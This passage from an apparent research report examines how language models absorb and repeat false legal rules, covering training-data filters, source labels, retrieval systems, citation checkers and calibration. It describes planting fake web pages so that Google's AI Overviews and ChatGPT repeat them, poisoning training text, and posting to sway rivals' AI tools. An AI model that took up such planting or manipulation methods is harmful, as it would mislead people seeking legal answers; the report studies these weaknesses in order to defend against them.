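Many legal rules are conventions. A legislature can set a notice period at two months or three, charge £13 or £100 for a registration, and accept an email or require a signature. General knowledge seldom shows which option it chose. The claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law, by contrast, conflicts with much of what a model has learned about planets and orbits.

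A false rule resembles the more plausible claims in *Believe It or Not*. An invented rule that takes effect after a model's training data ends would resemble the most plausible ones, because the data might contain nothing that contradicts it. If the comparison holds, models should learn false law more easily than false science, stick to it when challenged, and often ignore warnings in the text.

This is an inference, because none of these experiments compared false rules with other kinds of false claim. The Kansas amendment is the closest example, but it is a single claim and mainly concerns the result of a vote. Some false rules are implausible, such as a driving curfew imposed by a federal government that does not make road rules.

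Models have already learned a lot of real law, which could contradict a false rule just as physics contradicts a false law of gravity, but this does not always keep them from believing the false rule. The best models of late 2026 cited almost no nonexistent sections of Thai law from memory. Llama, however, had learned the result of the Kansas vote before its extra training, and this did not protect it. Existing knowledge should help most with famous rules that have not changed for years, and much less with obscure rules or recent amendments, where models have done badly without documents.

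A more serious objection is that finetuning differs from pretraining. The last stage of the Kansas model's training included 40,000 consistent documents about one claim, half of all the documents in that stage. A fake article about a curfew would be a tiny part of a pretraining corpus, and denials elsewhere in the corpus might counteract it. A model may need fewer pages to learn a plausible claim, but a handful may still be too few.

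True legal rules are as arbitrary as false ones and should be just as easy to learn. Because legal rules are set by convention, a model can't reject a false version as implausible, so what it comes to believe depends more on how many pages state each version.

Researchers could test the argument with real rules that appear on few pages of an open training corpus. For each rule, they would write one false version that changes an arbitrary detail and another that conflicts with a general legal principle. They would also need false scientific claims about equally obscure subjects. They could then add 10, 100 or 1,000 documents for each claim to the corpus, with and without warnings or accurate pages, and pretrain models from scratch.

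If the argument is right, the models should learn the arbitrary false rules from fewer documents than the other claims, and warnings should do less to prevent this. If they learn all the equally obscure claims at the same rate, the weakness comes from the models' lack of knowledge and has little to do with law. The tests should include both direct questions about the rule and practical tasks, such as drafting a tenant's objection to an eviction.

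## Filtering and labelling training text by source

Before training, a developer can remove text from doubtful sources or add text from official ones, which changes how many pages in the corpus state each version of a rule. The developer can also label each document with its source, in the hope that the model learns which sources to trust. Developers already filter most of the web text they use, but they designed those filters for other purposes.

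### What web filters measure

FineWeb is a large public collection of web text drawn from Common Crawl. According to *GneissWeb* (2025), its builders removed adult sites, non-English pages and near-duplicates, much as the makers of Olmo 3 did. They also dropped pages where at most 12% of lines ended in punctuation or at least 67% were shorter than 30 characters. Rules like these remove menus, lists of links and broken pages.

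Many developers, including Olmo 3's, then score each page's quality with a small program called a classifier. Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2025), in *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, explain the usual method. The classifier learns to tell a sample of good text, such as Wikipedia articles or clear answers to questions, from a sample of ordinary web pages, and the developer keeps the pages it scores highest. An ideal classifier would give page x the score:

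s(x) = p_good(x) / (p_good(x) + p_web(x))

Here p_good(x) and p_web(x) are the probabilities of finding a page like x in the good sample and the web sample. If a kind of page makes up 2% of the good sample and 0.5% of the web sample, it scores 0.8. An article about an invented rule gets the same score as a genuine news report if the classifier cannot distinguish their wording.

Nait Saada and colleagues conclude that this kind of "quality" is close to similarity in style or subject. Even so, small models trained on more strictly selected text generally did better on a standard question-answering test.

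FineWeb-Edu is a stricter version of FineWeb that selects pages for educational value. Its builders had Meta's Llama 3 score sample pages from 0 to 5, then trained a small classifier to imitate the scores. The scoring instructions, reproduced in *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024), award a point for introducing "key concepts relevant to school curricula". The version that *Adapting English Quality Classifiers for Multilingual LLM Pretraining Data Selection* (2026) still uses also awards a point for "a clear and consistent writing style". No point depends on whether the page is true. A recent German filter, described in *Repetition over Diversity* (2026), adds scores for coherence and information value, and a detailed article about a driving curfew could score well on both.

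*Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (2022) examines how such scores relate to accuracy, using a reconstruction of OpenAI's filter for GPT-3. The reconstructed filter's scores did not differ significantly between about 9,900 articles from news outlets that fact-checkers rated as reliable and 7,700 from outlets they rated as unreliable.

Changing only a web page's style can be enough for it to pass a quality filter. In *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026) had a language model rewrite 100,000 web pages in the style of Wikipedia while keeping the same information. The average FineWeb-Edu score rose from 1.19 to 1.49, and scores rose in all 26 subject areas examined. With three different classifiers, 5% to 7% of pages went from failing to passing. Human raters scored a sample of 100 pages an average of 0.77 points lower than a Llama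 model did, but these pages were chosen because their scores changed most after rewriting.

In *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026), Zhang, Jiang and colleagues ran text with deliberate errors through several public filtering systems. The systems removed some of it because of its format, but none because of its errors. *Blu-WERP (Web Extraction and Refinement Pipeline)* (2025) acknowledges that its system does not check facts and may keep misinformation.

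Under the counting rule, a filter helps only if it removes a larger share of the false pages than of the true ones. Suppose again that 320 pages assert a curfew and 80 deny it. A filter that removes half of each leaves 160 and 40, so the model still gives the curfew a probability of 80%. However, with fewer pages about the curfew, the model might not learn either answer.

### Collections of official legal text

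*Pile of Law*, a 256-gigabyte collection from 2022, includes statutes, judgments, casebooks, contracts and legislative records. Henderson and colleagues chose material that was already public and mostly under permissive licences. They also compared the filters used to build five earlier training corpora. These filters targeted duplicates, offensive words and badly formed pages, but none tested whether the text was true.

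*Pile of Law* also includes court filings, in which each side argues for its own reading of the law, so a model trained on them learns from the losing arguments too. The 2022 collection predates ChatGPT, but a developer who updated it with recent filings would probably add some cases invented by chatbots.

*The KL3M Data Project* (Bommarito, Bommarito and Katz, 2025) describes KL3M, a newer and larger collection of over 132 million documents from 16 sources. Its builders offer a ready-made selection of 579.8 billion tokens, about a tenth the size of Olmo 3's pretraining text. The sources include US federal regulations, agency questions and answers, and congressional hearings.

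The builders select documents by copyright and licence so that developers can use the text without being sued. They left out Wikipedia because its licence requires anyone who reuses the text to credit its authors and share the result on the same terms. Selection does not depend on whether a statement of law is correct or still in force, so a repealed regulation could qualify.

KL3M's most useful feature for this problem is that it stores each original file with its provenance, the details of where it came from. A developer could use these details to select texts from only some publishers or look for documents that a court later corrected.

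Official text also rarely contradicts an invented rule, because a state's road rules do not list restrictions that nobody has enacted. Transport WA did publish a denial, but adding one more copy to the example above would make the count 320 to 81, and the curfew would still have a probability of about 80%. A developer would have to add 240 copies to reduce that probability to 50%.

### Training with source addresses

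A developer can label each document by putting its web address in front of it, without changing which documents the model learns from. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (Gao, Wettig and colleagues, 2025) describes a version called Metadata Conditioning then Cooldown. For the first 90% of training, each document begins with a line such as "URL: en.wikipedia.org". The loss covers only the document, so the model can use the address to predict the text but does not learn to write addresses. The last 10% of training uses documents without addresses, because a model trained only with addresses does worse when they are missing.

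A 1.6-billion-parameter model trained this way on 160 billion tokens matched the average score of an ordinary model trained on 240 billion. Experiments with scrambled addresses suggested that the labels help mainly by grouping documents from the same source. The developer therefore doesn't have to decide in advance which sources are good.

The labels can also affect answers after training. On a test of everyday knowledge, the model got 54.7% right with no web address before the question, 60.9% with the address of a trivia site, and 53.6% with the address of 4chan, a forum known for offensive posts.

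Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi (2025), in *URLs Help, Topics Guide*, saved even more training by labelling text with full page addresses. After 60 billion tokens, their labelled model matched the average score of an ordinary model trained on 100 billion, but only when the prompt included five worked examples. With no examples, the two kinds of model did about equally well. Labels giving a quality score or a topic did not speed up training, and adding a quality score to the address cancelled the benefit. They also could not reproduce the advantage of the cooldown method, perhaps because they used different data and tests.

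Labels did harm in a study by Higuchi, Nishikawa and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?*. They trained models on sequences of symbols from an artificial grammar with five levels, each with two possible sets of rules. The labels revealed which rules had produced a sequence, and half of the training sequences had no labels. The researchers then gave the models the start of a new sequence, without labels, and checked whether they completed it correctly:

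| Levels revealed by the labels | Correct after 5 symbols | Correct after 10 symbols | Correct after 50 symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81% | 83% | 83% |
| Three | 7% | 88% | 86% |
| Five | 0% | 74% | 82% |

The models trained with labels had become worse at inferring which rules applied from a short prompt. Artificial grammar is very different from law, but people's legal questions are often short. Someone who asks "Can I object by email?" gives a model few clues about the country or the kind of source that would answer it.

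### Do labels help a model resist false claims?

These three studies measured how efficiently models learn and how well they do on general tests. None tested whether labels make models less likely to repeat false claims added to the training text. *Beyond URLs* (2025) continues the work on efficiency, using more detailed labels and also placing labels after the text, so that the model has to predict them.

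Of the ten benchmarks that Gao and colleagues used, TruthfulQA comes closest to testing resistance to falsehood, because its questions are designed to provoke popular misconceptions. The labelled model scored 38.5 and the ordinary one 35.2, but giving the ordinary model more training text, or more strictly filtered text, raised its score to 37.8. The researchers trained each model only once, so the remaining difference of 0.7 points is too small to attribute to the labels.

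Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023) tested learned trust more directly in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*. They gave famous people made-up names and trained a model on definitions such as "xyz is Cleopatra", along with questions and answers about xyz. Each definition began with one of two tags made of random letters. One tag was used only for definitions that agreed with the answers, and the other only for definitions that contradicted them.

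The researchers then trained the model on new definitions with the same tags but no questions and answers. When it answered questions about the new names, the model relied more on definitions with the reliable tag. It had learned something like trust in a source, although nothing in the second stage rewarded this. The difference was small but statistically significant, and it was greater in larger models.

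When the researchers asked directly who a made-up name referred to, the model did better on definitions with a tag it had never encountered than on those with the reliable tag. This result is harder to explain than the others, and it did not occur when they combined the two stages of training. They used only simple artificial data, so it is unclear whether a model learns to trust a government website in the same way.

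A model that learns to rely on a source can also pick up its errors. In another version of the experiment, the reliable tag came before a correct definition 95% of the time, and the unreliable tag came before a wrong one equally often. The model then relied more on wrong definitions with the reliable tag than on correct definitions with the unreliable one.

In *Correct Labels Are Not Enough*, Jia and Wu (2026) found a stronger dependence in a different setting. They finetuned models on multiple-choice questions in which the note "(Reward: 5)" always appeared beside the correct option. When they moved the note to a wrong option, the models chose that option 97% to 100% of the time. Telling two of the models to ignore the note made almost no difference. Without notes, the models still answered 72% to 78% of the questions correctly, so an ordinary test would not have revealed the problem.

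A note beside an answer is a much stronger hint than a website's address. Dependence on the note also varied with how often it had been right in training. On a set of science questions, a model followed a misplaced note 95% of the time if the note had always been right, but only 5% of the time if it had been right half the time. Official websites are right far more than half the time, so a model might come to depend heavily on their labels. Developers could check this by giving a model the same false claim under official and unofficial addresses.

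### The case for filtering by source

The case for removing doubtful sources assumes that the source of a legal claim predicts whether it is true, that developers can identify sources across the whole web, and that filtering removes little of value.

A source's reputation is useful evidence about a claim but cannot settle whether it is true. Nearly everything GK Spatios published about road rules was probably false, and a transport department's website is usually right. But the order of 11 April 2023 in *Mata v. Avianca* is a genuine court document that lists six invented cases without any warning, and the £13 company fee was on GOV.UK. A careful housing lawyer's blog might also explain a change in the law before the official guidance does. *Multi-Channel Mitigation of Source-Trust Shortcuts in Fact-Checking RL Agents* (2026) makes a similar argument about automated fact-checking, where reliability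 ratings are themselves open to dispute.

Some official sites are easy to identify because governments control addresses ending in .gov or .gov.uk, but other sources are much harder. The sample of Common Crawl that Wettig and colleagues sorted came from millions of small websites, most of which nobody has assessed. Existing ratings focus on news outlets. One widely used service, Media Bias/Fact Check, is contested and concentrates on the English-speaking world, according to *Brand-as-Memory* (2026).

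Ratings also go out of date when a web address changes hands. Several of the fake news sites that Pickr found in Australia used addresses that had belonged to real businesses. A developer who trusted such an address for its earlier reputation would let in the invented rules, and blocking it completely would also remove the old restaurant menus, though that loss is minor. To separate the two, the developer would need to know who controlled the address when the crawler visited.

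Filtering can also disadvantage some writers and styles. *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* used the rebuilt GPT-3 filter to score 910,000 articles from American high school newspapers. Rural schools got lower scores even after accounting for local house prices and education. The effects of location, house prices and education were each modest, but together they favoured wealthy, urban, well-educated places. Opinion pieces that used words such as "I" or "you" scored about five percentage points lower. Legal advice for the public often addresses the reader as "you" to make it easier to follow, so a filter like this might give it a lower score.

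A filter for school-level educational value could also reject a page about eviction notices because schools don't teach the subject. The threshold matters too, since raising the minimum FineWeb-Edu score from 2 to 3 cuts the collection from 5.4 trillion tokens to 1.3 trillion. Some good text is missing before filtering starts. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues cite a finding that the owners of more than 28% of the most important, actively maintained sources in C4, another web corpus, completely blocked crawlers between 2023 and 2024.

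Removing accurate pages can undo much of a filter's benefit. If a filter removed 300 of the 320 pages that assert the curfew and none of the 80 denials, the curfew's probability would fall from 80% to 20%. If it also removed 60 of the denials, 20 pages of each kind would remain and the probability would be 50%. The only page that explains a little-known rule in ordinary language might be a blog, and removing that page would create a data void in the corpus.

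### Which false claims each measure would catch

The table gives the effects expected from how each measure works. No experiment has compared the three measures on the six kinds of false legal claim.

| Kind of false claim | Removing doubtful sources | Adding official text | Labelling sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented authority | Misses those in court records | Helps little, and may add more | May backfire if a court printed it |
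| Invented quotation or holding | Catches few | Helps if the real judgment is included | Helps little |
| Invented rule with no citation | Works well against known fake sites | Helps only if an official denial exists | Could help |
| Proposal reported as law | Catches few | Helps if the text shows its legal status | Needs a label for status |
| Repealed or overruled law | Catches few | May add old versions | Needs a label for dates |
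| Open question stated as settled | Catches few | Helps if it includes both sides' rulings | Needs a label for jurisdiction |

Removing sources works best against invented rules such as the driving curfew, because whole websites exist to publish them. It does little about a reputable newspaper that reports a bill as though it had passed, or a law firm's old post about a rule that has since changed. Blocking those publishers would also remove much accurate reporting.

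Address labels would help with the curfew only if the question also had a label. Suppose that all 320 false pages come from fake news sites and all 80 denials from government sites. By the counting rule, a model would give the denial a probability of 100% after a government address, but without an address it would give the curfew 80%. The company running the chatbot could add an official address to every legal question, much as Gao and colleagues added the trivia site's address. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) report in *Whose Facts Win?* that models already tend to favour institutional sources named in a prompt, although repetition can reverse this.

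Many false legal claims are true of another place, and there is some evidence that labels help with these. Mukherjee, Zhu and Anastasopoulos (2026), in *MAPLE*, give the example of when the school year starts, which depends on the country. They trained models on news articles with or without labels for the web address, country and continent. They then asked 1,700 questions that did not name a country, each with first one country's label and then another's, and checked whether the models' preferences changed to match.

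A model with three billion parameters switched correctly on 24.1% of the questions when trained with labels and 21.4% when trained without them. For a smaller model, the figures were 7.8% and 6.0%. The improvement is modest, and even the better model failed on about three-quarters of the questions. The questions covered institutions, education and sport as well as government, so results for legal rules alone could differ.

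Training text needs a separate label for its date. A date on the German landlord's 2023 post, for instance, would help a model learn the signature rule as a fact about 2023. The collection that Mukherjee and colleagues used recorded each article's year, but their labels did not include it. A correct publication date would not solve the whole problem, because someone can copy the old rule into a new page in 2026. Labels also need to show when each version of a statute was in force and whether a bill became law.

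Invented legal authorities are the hardest false claims for all three measures to prevent, because a model can make up a case like "Graham v. Nyquist" without copying it from any document. Official collections give a model many more real case names to learn, but do not stop it from combining them into names of cases that don't exist.

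## Answering from retrieved documents

A developer can also give the model documents to answer from, without changing the training text. Retrieval suits legal questions because a search system can fetch the current statute when someone asks about it, so the model doesn't have to rely on its training for the version in force. But the model may repeat a false claim from the documents or misread a true one.

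### From question to citation

Suppose a German tenant facing eviction asks a chatbot, "Can I send my hardship objection by email?" The answer has been yes since January 2025, but a landlord's 2023 blog post still says that the tenant must sign by hand. A typical system goes through six steps, and a false claim can enter at any of them:

1. The software turns the question into a search query. If the query leaves out Germany, the results may describe another country's law. A false assumption, as in "when does the over-60s curfew start?", also goes into the query and favours pages that share it.
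2. A search system compares the query with the documents in its index. It may match words, or it may compare embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a passage. The landlord's chatty post may resemble the question more closely than the civil code does.
3. The system ranks the matches and keeps a few. A false page can come first, as when Google ranked an invented coffee-cup fine above the Queensland government's own page.
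4. The software copies the chosen documents, or extracts from them, into the prompt. An extract can lose the date of a post, or the sentence in which a judge rejects the argument just described.
5. The model writes an answer. It may misread the documents, or follow an old rule that its training text stated far more often than the new one.
6. The system adds citations. A link can lead to a real page that does not support the sentence it follows.

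*Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2025) explains why the search steps are especially hard in law. A passage that closely matches the question may apply only under special conditions, and some questions are so new that no document settles them.

### Legal research tools in 2024

Companies that sell legal databases have promoted retrieval as a way to avoid hallucinations. LexisNexis advertised "linked hallucination-free legal citations", and an executive at Thomson Reuters, which owns Westlaw, said that retrieval cut hallucinations in its tool "to nearly zero". Magesh and colleagues tested three products from these two companies and, for comparison, GPT-4 without any documents. Lexis+ AI and Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research search large collections of cases and statutes, while Ask Practical Law AI searches only guidance by Thomson Reuters' own lawyers.

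The researchers prepared 202 questions and registered them publicly before the test, so they could not choose questions afterwards to make the tools look bad. Eighty were general research questions, some from bar exam courses. Another 70 had answers that depended on the place or date, 22 contained a false assumption about the law, and 30 asked for simple facts such as who wrote an opinion.

The researchers counted an answer as a hallucination if it contained a false statement or cited a source that did not support it. This definition covers both copied and invented falsehoods. They classed an answer as incomplete if the tool failed to address the question, or answered correctly but cited nothing. They graded every answer by hand. Another grader, who had not seen the first grades, agreed with them on 85% of a sample of 48.

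Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI each gave false or misleading answers to about 17% of the questions, and Westlaw's tool did so for 33%. All three did better than GPT-4. Lexis+ AI answered 65% of the questions accurately and Westlaw's tool about 42%. Ask Practical Law AI answered only 19% accurately, because 62% of its answers were incomplete. About half of its complete answers were therefore wrong. Westlaw's answers were the longest, averaging 350 words against 219 for Lexis+ AI, which left more room for mistakes.

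Many of the errors came from misreading real cases. Lexis+ AI described a Missouri law against sleeping on state land and cited the state supreme court decision that struck it down. Westlaw's tool stated that a court had found a federal sentencing provision unconstitutional, but the court had rejected the defendant's argument that it was. Both errors came from text that appears in the opinion but was not the court's decision.

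In another answer, Lexis+ AI gave the "undue burden" test for abortion restrictions, which comes from *Planned Parenthood v. Casey*, a case the Supreme Court overruled in 2022. The tool cited *Planned Parenthood v. Reynolds*, which describes the old test and which no court has overruled. A lawyer who looked up only *Reynolds* in a citator could have missed that *Casey* had been overruled.

Retrieval did not stop the tools from making things up either. Westlaw's tool quoted a nonexistent paragraph of the federal bankruptcy rules. When the researchers asked Lexis+ AI for notable opinions by Luther A. Wilgarten, a fictional judge, it offered a real but obscure case by another judge.

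These figures are more than two years old, and the companies have had time to improve their products. The researchers ran the Westlaw questions in late May 2024 and the others between 22 March and 22 April that year. Later tests examined other systems. In the German tests on amended law, web search usually helped, and a collection of statutes marked with their dates helped more. Search did not, however, help GPT-4o on the claims in CaseFacts.

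A New York Times test found that Google's AI Overviews were accurate 91% of the time, according to *The AI Slop Loop* by Lily Ray, a search consultant. But 56% of the accurate answers linked to sources that did not fully support them, up from 37% with an earlier Gemini model.

### Which document the model follows

When retrieved pages disagree, the model has to follow one of them, report both or decline to answer. Schuster and colleagues studied this choice in 13 open models with 3 to 72 billion parameters. They showed each model two tables that described the same fictional person, place or organisation but differed in one detail, such as a date of birth. They first recorded the probability the model gave each answer when neither table had a source. Then they credited the tables to invented sources, such as a government agency and a social media user, and measured how much the probabilities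 changed.

The models favoured government agencies most, then newspapers, and private individuals and social media users least. Eleven of the 13 models preferred both kinds of institution to both kinds of individual. The models also favoured newspapers with larger circulations and accounts with more followers. When the researchers added "Can't be answered" as an option, most models seldom chose it, although nothing in the prompt could settle the disagreement between sources.

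Repetition overturned this ranking. The researchers set one government table against a social media claim that appeared in three different ways:

| How the social media claim appeared | Average shift caused, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Two identical tables from two users | 33.9 |
| Two identical tables from the same user | 30.0 |
| One table credited to two users | 6.2 |

All the models switched to the social media version when its table appeared twice, even under a single username. When the table appeared once but named two users, they kept to the government's version. The models therefore responded mainly to the repeated text and hardly at all to the number of people behind it. If a search about the driving curfew returned three rewritten copies of the story and one denial from a transport department, a model might likewise favor the story over the denial.

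Telling the models to ignore simple repetition weakened its effect but usually did not restore the original ranking. Extra training worked better. Schuster and colleagues trained a small Gemma model to give the same answer with and without a repeated table, and told it to consider credibility. In a comparison between a government source and an unnamed one, this cut the effect of repetition by 79.2% and kept 72.5% of the original preference for the government source. A search system could also remove identical copies before they reach the prompt, but rewritten articles are harder to detect. The experiment used short tables and multiple-choice answers, and the models could not reason before answering, so the exact figures may not carry over to a modern chatbot.

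*The SMeL Test* (Ahdritz and Kleiman, 2025) used longer documents that imitated real sources, from Encyclopaedia Britannica to fan fiction. The documents described fictional government agencies, crimes and natural disasters, so the models could not already know the answers. The researchers told the models to disregard untrustworthy sources. The table shows how often three models failed, with ranges because the rate depended on the sources used.

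| Task | GPT-4o | o3 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decline to answer when only an unreliable document has the answer | 99–100% | 99–100% | 37–71% |
| Choose between a reliable and an unreliable document | 10–34% | 1–28% | 3–29% |
| Write a summary that leaves out the unreliable document | 20–79% | 41–87% | 5–67% |

OpenAI's o3 usually made the right choice when a reliable document contradicted the unreliable one, but it repeated the unreliable document almost every time when there was no other. It could therefore repeat a false curfew story until an official denial is available to retrieve.

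The models could identify which sources were better, but their answers did not always reflect this. In one summary task, Gemini's reasoning described fan fiction as "not a factual source", but its summary still included a "Climate Resilience Grant Program" that appeared only in the fan fiction. If the agency had been real, the summary would have attributed an invented policy to the government.

Pradhan and Goley (2026), in *Trust, but Don't Verify*, found a similar gap in six models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.4. They wrote workplace conversations in which four sources disagreed about a number, such as the share of customers a company keeps. One source sometimes supported its figure with impossible statistics, such as a margin of error of 0.03 percentage points from a study of 2,400 people. All six models nearly always caught that error when they reviewed the claim alone. In the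 conversations, however, impossible statistics increased a source's influence about 74% as much as valid ones did. Claude Sonnet 4.5 called the margin "suspicious" in its reasoning but still gave the analyst "significant weight".

General advice to think critically had no useful effect. A checklist that named the exact errors made some models rely less on the bad statistics, but those models also relied less on good ones. Opus 4.5 distinguished between the two to some extent: on a scale where 1 means following the source completely, its score fell from 0.67 to 0.28 for impossible statistics and from 0.68 to 0.50 for valid ones. Invented rules include exact fines, start dates and agency names, which may influence models in the same way, but Pradhan and Goley did not test legal details.

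Real websites are harder for models to rank than invented ones with obvious labels. *Information Discernment in Large Language Models* (Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues, 2026) asked 13 models questions with numerical answers, then gave them a different figure attributed to one of 132 real news sites with published reliability scores. The models changed their answers by almost the same amount for reliable and unreliable sites. A site's popularity mattered about twice as much as its reliability, but both effects were small. Newer and larger models were better at accepting figures that brought them closer to the truth, but no better at telling reliable sites from unreliable ones. Several simple instructions helped, including asking the model to rate the site before answering.

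If models recognise kinds of source more easily than quality within a kind, this fits the ranking that Schuster and colleagues found. In that case, a site like GK Spatios could benefit from looking like a newspaper. Ashkinaze and colleagues also found that models used outside information best on subjects where their own answers were already good. That is a problem for obscure law, where a model most needs the documents.

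### Planted pages

The invented Australian road rules reached AI answers without anyone setting up the pages as a test, but Ray ran a deliberate test in January 2026. She published an AI-written blog article about a fake Google "core update" (a major change in how Google ranks pages). The article said Google had approved the update "between slices of leftover pizza".

Within 24 hours, Google's AI Overviews presented the update as real. When asked about the pizza, the overview repeated the detail and connected it to Google's actual trouble with pizza questions in 2024. ChatGPT also repeated the story but noted that it did not match Google's formal announcements. Ray deleted the article when other sites began to spread it.

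Ray's blog was well known in her field, which may have helped. But the BBC reporter Thomas Germain tried the same thing on a personal site with little traffic, as he explains in Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*. He wrote that competitive hot dog eating was popular among technology journalists and ranked himself first. Google and ChatGPT repeated this within a day, but Anthropic's Claude did not. According to Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything*, Google's data showed almost no searches for the subject, so Germain had no competition.

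A rival reporter then published a page that put herself first, but it failed. Germain thinks his claim had grown stronger because a BBC article and several blogs repeated it, even though the BBC article said it was false. If he is right, a fact-check can help the page it debunks, but he is guessing from one failed attempt.

Neither test involved law, but both used subjects that no reliable page covered, and the same is usually true of invented rules. *Google's AI Search Can Be Tricked by Fake Web Pages* (Ticong, 2026) quotes a consultant who warned that bad legal information could lead someone to break the law in their own state.

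Google told the BBC that data voids can produce poor results and that it was working to stop AI Overviews from appearing in such cases. It also changed its written definition of spam, which now includes "attempting to manipulate generative AI responses in Google Search". The old definition, which Search Engine Land reproduces, mentioned only ranking. According to PPC Land's *Google spam policies now officially cover AI Overviews and AI Mode* (2026), the 15 May change clarified existing policy and added no new rules. The revised policy lets Google remove a page like Germain's after finding it, but does not affect how a model treats the only page on a subject.

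### Before and after a fact-check

A fact-check can fill a data void, and Full Fact has tested how much this helps. From February 2026, its reporters asked ChatGPT, Grok and three Gemini models a neutral question about each claim they were checking, just before publishing their article and again afterwards. In the first five months they recorded 39 major errors, 33 before publication and six after. One recorded error can cover several models that made the same mistake.

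Most of the errors were about pictures and videos, such as an AI-generated photograph of a broken aircraft window. A few were about official acts. Grok treated an unrelated council lease notice as proof of early preparations for a new government office in Manchester. One Gemini model produced the false claim that King Charles had intervened in London's affairs, with links to fake news articles of the kind Full Fact often debunks.

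Publishing a fact-check often improved the models' answers. Every model that had been wrong about the aircraft window gave the right answer afterwards, and some answers cited the fact-check. But two Gemini models still described a fake image of Earth as real after Full Fact had debunked it. Grok stopped repeating a quotation falsely attributed to Zohran Mamdani, the mayor of New York, but its answer then stated that he was not the mayor.

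Full Fact does not say how many questions it asked, so an error rate cannot be calculated from the 39 errors. It also tested the models through an interface for software developers. OpenAI objected that this was not the usual ChatGPT experience, and that asking about links to social media posts differed from supplying the pictures themselves. Google said that the Gemini models were out of date and that its website debunked the same claims when its staff tried them. Google ran that retest after Full Fact contacted it, when the fact-checks may already have been online.

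### Contribution or manipulation

Google's spam rule depends on the publisher's intent, which is often hard to know. When Charlotin asked who could review a French budget adopted by ordinance, even Harvey, an AI tool made for lawyers, gave the conclusion of Denys de Béchillon's free blog post and acknowledged contrary views only later. Charlotin notes that models sometimes cited the same sources but reached different conclusions, so an answer can cite good sources and still be wrong.

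De Béchillon's post was a useful contribution to a public debate, but someone with a case before the courts could publish a similar post to influence the other side's AI tools. Charlotin calls this "jurisquatting", after the practice of occupying a space before others do. He suggests looking at the author's interest, the post's timing and the author's status. A lawyer with a pending case has more to gain than a scholar does, and a post written before the debate starts has more influence than one that joins a crowded field. Status matters because a government's explanatory notes may carry extra weight.

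Disclosure, the usual remedy for a conflict of interest, works poorly when readers see only an AI summary. If a law firm states at the foot of its post that it represents one side, the summary can leave that statement out.

Accuracy can distinguish some posts that were written for the same motive. Transport WA published its denial of the curfew partly to fill a gap, and few people would object, because the denial was accurate. GK Spatios filled the same gap with a claim it had made up. When a question is unsettled, though, the accuracy of a post can't be judged yet. The system's answer would then be more useful if it included a note that the question is open and that the answer rests mainly on one author.

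Charlotin expects more lawyers to publish their views openly so that AI systems will find them. This could fill data voids with competing arguments. He also thinks answers may come to depend on which paywalled journals each system can read, so two lawyers with different subscriptions could get different accounts of the same law.

### Checking citations after drafting

Software can also check a document after a person or a model has written it. To measure how well this works, Liu and colleagues assembled 1,300 short legal texts with 4,499 citations, of which 1,107 contained errors. A thousand of the texts were excerpts from federal appeal briefs filed between 2012 and 2021, before lawyers used chatbots. The researchers inserted errors into half of these. The other 300 were language models' statements of what a case had decided, and only 42 of those were correct.

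The researchers tested models on 390 of the texts. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.8 did best. GPT-5 could search a free database of court opinions and the web for up to 30 steps, and Claude Opus 4.8 ran in Claude Code with similar tools. The table shows the share of each kind of error that these two systems found.

| Error | Example | GPT-5 | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The case does not exist | A volume of a reporter series that nobody publishes | 100% | 93.5% |
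| The name and number belong to different cases | *Boone v. Vinson* with the number of *Cinel v. Connick* | 100% | 83.8% |
| The page is wrong | Page 511 for page 514 | 52.8% | 3.6% |
| The quotation is altered | "resides within those exclusions" for "falls within those carve-outs" | 95.2% | 71.7% |
| The case does not support the claim | The Eighth Amendment named in place of a local statute | 83.2% | 66.4% |

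Models found many more errors when they could search. GPT-5 found 58.2% of all the errors without search and 84.4% with it, although the version with search also kept a running record of what it had checked, which may have helped. Qwen3.6-27B, a much smaller open model, went from 31.5% to 65.0%.

False alarms are the main drawback. Only 40.8% of the passages that GPT-5 flagged when using search contained an error, so a clerk checking them would spend more than half the time on correct citations. Claude's warnings were right 76.1% of the time, but it found only 62.8% of the errors. The researchers put errors into half of the excerpts, and in briefs with fewer errors, a larger share of the warnings would be false.

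Some false alarms occurred because the free database lacked 132 of the correct citations in the test. Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 65.9% of these as false, while GPT-5 flagged 25.0% and confirmed others through web pages or opinions that cited the same case. Free copies also often omit the official page numbers, which publishers add, and this explains much of the poor result for citations with wrong page numbers.

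Liu, Stammbach and Henderson explain in *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?* that a database lookup can catch a nonexistent case or a mismatched name, but catching other errors requires the text of the opinion. The lookup has to use a list of real cases, because a search of the open web for an invented case such as *Varghese* will find plenty of pages that mention it, even though Westlaw and Lexis try not to link invented cases.

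Even with the text of a case, a checker deciding whether it supports a claim has to find the relevant passage, tell the court's decision from the losing side's argument, and compare it with a claim in different words. The checker must also find out whether a later court or legislature has changed the rule, which the free database does not record. The commercial research tools failed at these tasks in 2024, so a checking model can misread an opinion in the same way as the model that wrote the brief.

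Even the 83.2% figure may not hold for real filings. The researchers made many of the false statements by altering correct ones, and a chatbot's own mistakes may be easier or harder to spot. The excerpts were also short, typically with two citations, yet GPT-5 ran out of steps on 29.5% of them. The longest brief the team collected had 193 pages and more than 1,000 citations.

Liu and colleagues suggest that courts could screen documents as people file them, and that free access to official opinions would help both software and people without lawyers. Canada's free database, CanLII, lets a person check whether most cited cases exist, but it does not let AI agents search it. These measures would not catch a rule stated without a citation, such as the driving curfew.

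## Making a model's confidence match its accuracy

Neither filtering nor retrieval removes every false legal claim, so readers need some sign of which answers are likely to be wrong. Ideally, a chatbot would answer the questions it usually gets right and decline the rest. That works only if the model's confidence is a good guide to its accuracy.

### Measuring calibration

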